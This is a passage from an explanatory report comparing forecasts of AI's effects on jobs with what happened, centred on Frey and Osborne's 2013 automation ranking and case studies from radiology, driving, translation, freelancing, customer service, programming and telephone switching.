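The forecasters were too optimistic about only one of the five benchmarks. Forecasts for MATH and MMLU in the 2021 and 2022 contests had been much too low. Benchmark forecasts are therefore not consistently too high or too low.

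The evidence on real-world effects is thinner. The forecasters missed on revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra was one of the 421 forecasters, and *AI 2027* predicted revenue for the same year, so these records amount to little more than one observation of an unusually good year for AI companies. Forecasts of other real-world effects, including public concern and laundry-folding robots, erred in the opposite direction. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI rather than how much work it does for them.

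The evidence that forecasters are too confident is better. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results fell in the far tails of the forecasts. Steinhardt thinks most beginners underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. The errors on laundry and the Putnam, which were decades apart and in opposite directions, suggest widening the range at both ends.

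## How have forecasts about particular jobs compared with what happened?

Forecasts about jobs are harder to test than forecasts about benchmarks because employers may keep hiring people for work that a machine can do. The best-known ranking of jobs by how easily machines could take them over is more than ten years old, so economists have been able to compare it with what happened to employment.

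### Frey and Osborne's ranking

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, rated 702 US occupations for *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of other machine-learning researchers, they first labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

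They then described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings, which measure three kinds of ability they thought machines would lack for some time: handling objects in awkward places, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They fitted a statistical model of how the 70 labels were related to these ratings, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. These probabilities could contradict the original labels. For example, the researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model gave them a probability of 94%.

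| Occupation | Probability of being automatable |
|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Illustrators and other fine artists | 4.2% |
| Developers of application software | 4.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% |
| Taxi drivers | 89% |
| Telephone operators | 97% |

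Frey and Osborne's famous result was that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. They wrote that these jobs could potentially be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. Their estimate covered what technology could do and left out wages, regulation and public resistance. But they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which helps explain why many people took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. According to the New Statesman, one of the designers of Finland's basic-income trial cited the study.

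The researchers mainly checked the model by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This shows the researchers had labelled occupations consistently, but not that their labels were right. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt some of them. For instance, the researchers labelled accountants as automatable, although accountants also interview staff and give advice.

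The 47% figure also depends on choices that could easily have been different. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for employees only and got 64% with a cut-off of 50%, 48% with the original cut-off of 70%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) traces much of the figure to the yes-or-no labels, which push the model's estimates towards 0% or 100%. Studies that started from graded labels put only about 9% to 12% of workers above the 70% cut-off.

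### Did the ranking predict employment?

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. As the probabilities implied, employment grew more slowly in the high-risk occupations (about 7.4%) than in the others (10.9%), but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation between occupations. Economists already had a simpler way to predict which jobs technology would affect, which was to ask whether the work is routine. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for that, the probabilities added nothing measurable to the prediction. One of the largest errors was for personal care aides, whose numbers nearly doubled to more than two million despite a probability of 74%.

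*Oops the predicted 47 percent of job loss from AI didn't happen* (2022), from ITIF, a think tank critical of the study, extends the comparison to the end of 2021. The number of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest predicted probabilities of automation, had grown by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, had fallen by 8.9%. Across all occupations, the correlation between predicted risk and job loss was 0.26, so the ranking accounted for about 7% of the variation in job loss.

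International figures fit this kind of forecast better. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021) found that only a few occupational groups shrank between 2012 and 2019, including clerical support, printing and sales workers, and that all of them had started at high risk. It also found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. However, employment grew fastest in the countries with the most jobs at risk, so a high national figure like 47% did not indicate how total employment would change.

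Employment may also be the wrong measure. If a firm dismisses ten clerks and hires twelve people with other skills under the same job title, employment rises although ten people have lost their jobs. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used claims for unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020. Frey and Osborne's probabilities and several later scores were each poor predictors by themselves, but a combination of the scores explained an additional 18% of the variation in unemployment risk. The scores agree so little that an occupation can be rated safe in one study and exposed in another.

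All these tests end before ChatGPT had any effect, and the second of Frey and Osborne's two decades runs until 2033. The tests are good evidence that the ranking was a weak guide to the first decade.

### Why creative work looked safe

Frey and Osborne argued that the obstacle to automating creative work was stating what makes a picture or a story good clearly enough to put it into a program. Novelty was not the difficult part, in their view, because programs could already produce endless variations. They concluded that machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades.

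The same study describes how machine translation got around this problem. Nobody had to write down what makes a good translation, because a program could compare its output with millions of sentences that people had translated for the United Nations. Image generators and language models later learned from existing pictures and texts in much the same way. By the end of 2022, anyone could use software to generate an illustration or an article, but people still drove trucks.

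The study also found that low-paid jobs requiring little education were the most at risk. Frank and colleagues point out that jobs requiring more education appear to be more at risk under a newer score based on what language models can do.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne reconsidered their 2013 estimates and argued that these had given glimpses of what was coming. Their example was fashion models, whose work they had given a 98% probability of automation, because programs can now generate pictures of people who do not exist. A year before the 2023 paper, ITIF had listed fashion models among the jobs that obviously had little chance of automation. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*, Frey and Osborne now consider remote jobs more exposed than jobs that depend on meeting people.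 They expect firms to keep a person involved in most work because models still produce made-up facts.

### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He predicted that machines would read scans better than people within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI quickly matched radiologists at detecting single findings. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its CheXNet program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average radiologist in its test. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-assisted breast cancer screening found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two doctors, with 44% fewer readings.

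Deployment has been much slower, and demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* magazine in 2025 that US regulators had approved more than 700 AI tools for radiology. That year, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

Most of the approved tools look for one condition in one type of scan, so a hospital would need many of them to cover a radiologist's ordinary day. Reading scans also takes only 36% of a radiologist's time, by one estimate that Mousa cites, and the rest goes on work such as advising other doctors and supervising examinations. Even if machines did all the reading, with no one checking it, a radiologist could handle at most 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). A moderate rise in the number of scans would take up that extra capacity.

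Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thinks he was right about the direction, though wrong about the timing. Frey and Osborne's forecast was closer. They had no separate entry for radiologists, but they estimated a 0.4% probability that physicians' jobs could be automated.

### Driving

Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in part of Austin, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

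Its competitor Waymo, owned by Alphabet, has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. By comparison, Uber alone arranged about 270 million trips and deliveries a week worldwide in the autumn of 2025. Waymo has had to prepare each city separately, so the change has been abrupt in some neighbourhoods but has not reached most of the country.

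Trucks are further behind. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. By January 2026 its trucks had covered about 250,000 driverless miles. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so this equals about two and a half years of one driver's work. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers.

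The forecasters mostly underestimated how long it would take to get from a successful demonstration to a car that also copes with rare situations.

Technology had already changed taxi driving in a way that Frey and Osborne did not anticipate in their 89% estimate. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares taxi drivers with proofreaders between 1980 and 2018.

| | Employment | Hourly pay after inflation |
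|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | +249% | +16% |
| Proofreaders | −60% | +44% |
| Other occupations | +49% | +20% |

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls behind. This probably happened to taxi drivers, who no longer had to know the streets once they had satellite navigation. If the machine takes over the simple tasks, as spell-checkers did in proofreading, fewer people do the remaining work and they earn more. A forecast that gives only a probability of automation does not distinguish between these outcomes. Across some 300 occupations, Autor and Thompson find that jobs that came to require more expertise gained in pay and lost in employment, although this explains only a small part of the differences between occupations.

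### Translation

Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics studied occupations that well-known works had described as highly vulnerable to AI and robots, and found little sign of accelerating decline. According to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*, a newsletter article about his study, employment in 11 such occupations grew by 13.9% on average between 2008 and 2018. Among interpreters and translators, who are a standard example in writing about automation, it grew by 49.4%.

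Machine translation improved greatly during those years, especially after Google switched to neural networks in 2016. Translators' employment still grew, perhaps because companies were putting far more text online and selling to more countries. That growth can hide a negative effect of machine translation on jobs. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), compared US regions and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that the United States would otherwise have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023.

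Language models seem to have increased the pressure on translators. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said their income had fallen. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. Many translators now correct machine drafts for less than they used to charge for a translation, but they still count as employed translators.

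Translator employment rose after 2016, contrary to forecasts that translators would disappear. But it grew less than it otherwise would have, and some translators' earnings fell. People who cited rising employment as proof that the profession was safe overlooked both effects.

### Freelance writing and illustration

AI's effect on freelancers appeared within months. Online marketplaces record every order, so researchers could compare orders for work that AI does well with orders for other work, before and after a new tool came out.

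In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork. After the release of ChatGPT, people in writing-related occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month than comparable freelancers and earned 5.2% less. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, designers and other image makers got 3.7% fewer jobs and earned 9.4% less. Highly rated freelancers were also affected.

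*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, counts the jobs that clients advertised on a large platform. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that AI could easily do fell by 21%, and those for writing fell by 30%, compared with advertisements for work that needs manual skills. Image generators reduced advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling by 17%.

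The second study's figures are several times larger, partly because it counts the advertisements clients post, while the first follows freelancers, who can look for other work when they lose one kind of order. Both studies also compare affected freelancers with unaffected ones. If displaced writers took work in the comparison group, the difference between the groups would not exactly match the true loss.

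Neither study measures the whole profession. Novelists and magazines' staff illustrators do not appear on these platforms, and a client who stops advertising jobs there may have hired someone privately. The studies do show that deployment can be sudden when customers buy work by the piece, even though AI's finished work still often falls short of a professional's in tests.

Frey and Osborne's low probabilities for writers and illustrators were therefore their most consequential error. They gave technical writers a probability of 89%, because their group had labelled that occupation as automatable, but the same kind of model turned out to be able to draft both manuals and short stories.

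### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of AI in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI's models, had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said the average time to settle a request had fallen from 11 minutes to less than two.

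In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. The new hiring was small and Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many accounts treat this as the end of the experiment. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million.

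All of these figures come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for much of this period. "The work of 853 agents" means that the assistant answers as many requests as 853 people would, not that 853 people lost their jobs. Klarna buys much of its customer service from other firms, so any job losses would mostly be at those firms.

Klarna made the mistake of judging the assistant by its average performance. Most requests are simple questions about refunds, which a chatbot answers well, but customers most want a person for the rest, such as a disputed payment or a suspected fraud. The number of human agents can still shrink. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of US customer service representatives, an occupation of almost three million people, to decline slowly, by 5% between 2024 and 2034.

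### Programming

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. By September 2025 the forecast was clearly wrong for the world's programmers. It was too early even for Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged code was still a little over 80% in May 2026.

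Still, the forecast was more accurate about capability than Hinton's or Musk's. Within little more than a year, machines were writing most of the code at one of the most advanced companies, so dismissing the forecast as advertising would have been a bigger mistake than believing it. The forecast was wrong, however, to generalize from the pace at an AI company to the pace everywhere else.

The share of code that AI writes is also not the share of programmers it replaces. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak, while older developers fared much better. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused, as they do for other occupations exposed to AI.

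Frey and Osborne estimated a 48% probability of automation for computer programmers, who turn specifications into code, and 4.2% for developers of application software, who also decide what a program should do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly projects that the number of programmers will fall by 6% between 2024 and 2034, while the number of software developers and testers will rise by 15%. Change may be less gradual than those projections suggest if AI systems also become good at deciding what a program should do.

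### Telephone operators

The history of telephone operators covers a whole transition, from invention to the last job. In the early 20th century, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened when mechanical switching replaced the operators.

Each city switched over at a single moment, usually at night. Afterwards, the number of young women working there as operators fell by roughly 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators before the change were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. But young women who entered the labour market after the change were about as likely to find work as before, because offices and restaurants were hiring more of them.

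Across the country, the same change took most of a century. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, only began to introduce it in 1919. It had converted more than half of its network by 1940 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. In related work, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that the switchboard was connected to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T also had to change its telephones, telephone numbers and billing, and teach its customers to dial. A forecast that the occupation would end soon after the invention would have been decades too early.

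### Comparing the cases

The table classifies a change as sudden if most of it happened within about two years. For several entries, the classification depends on whether one looks at a task, a company or a whole country.

| Job | Capability | Deployment | What forecasters missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Sudden for single findings, gradual for the whole range of scans | Gradual | Reading scans is about a third of the work, and demand for scans grew |
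| Taxi and truck driver | Gradual | Gradual nationally, faster within a few cities | Rare situations took many years, and each new area needed preparation |
| Translator | Gradual, with jumps around 2016 and 2022 | Gradual | Demand grew, so the effect appeared first in slower hiring and lower fees |
| Freelance writer and illustrator | Sudden | Sudden on online platforms | Machines could learn taste from examples without anyone defining it |
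| Customer service agent | Sudden for simple requests | Sudden at Klarna, gradual in the occupation | A good average hid the difficult requests |
| Programmer | Gradual in tests, but fast | Sudden at some AI companies, gradual elsewhere | Other companies move more slowly, and writing code is only part of the job |
| Telephone operator | Gradual, and largely complete before deployment began | Sudden in each city, gradual nationally | The rest of the telephone system had to change too |

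Freelancers, whose customers faced few of the usual delays, were the only group for whom capability and deployment both came suddenly. In most of the other cases, the forecaster correctly predicted that machines would do an important task, but wrongly assumed that the task was the whole job or that one company was representative of the economy.

Seven famous cases cannot show how often such forecasts fail, because people remember spectacular mistakes better than dull successes. Many articles cite Hinton's remark about radiologists, but few mention that clerical and printing jobs shrank after economists rated them as high-risk. Handel's list has a similar bias, since it contains the occupations that authors chose to make automation sound dramatic. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, published a probability for every occupation in advance, so their critics can count both successes and failures.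 By that measure, the ranking was slightly better than chance.
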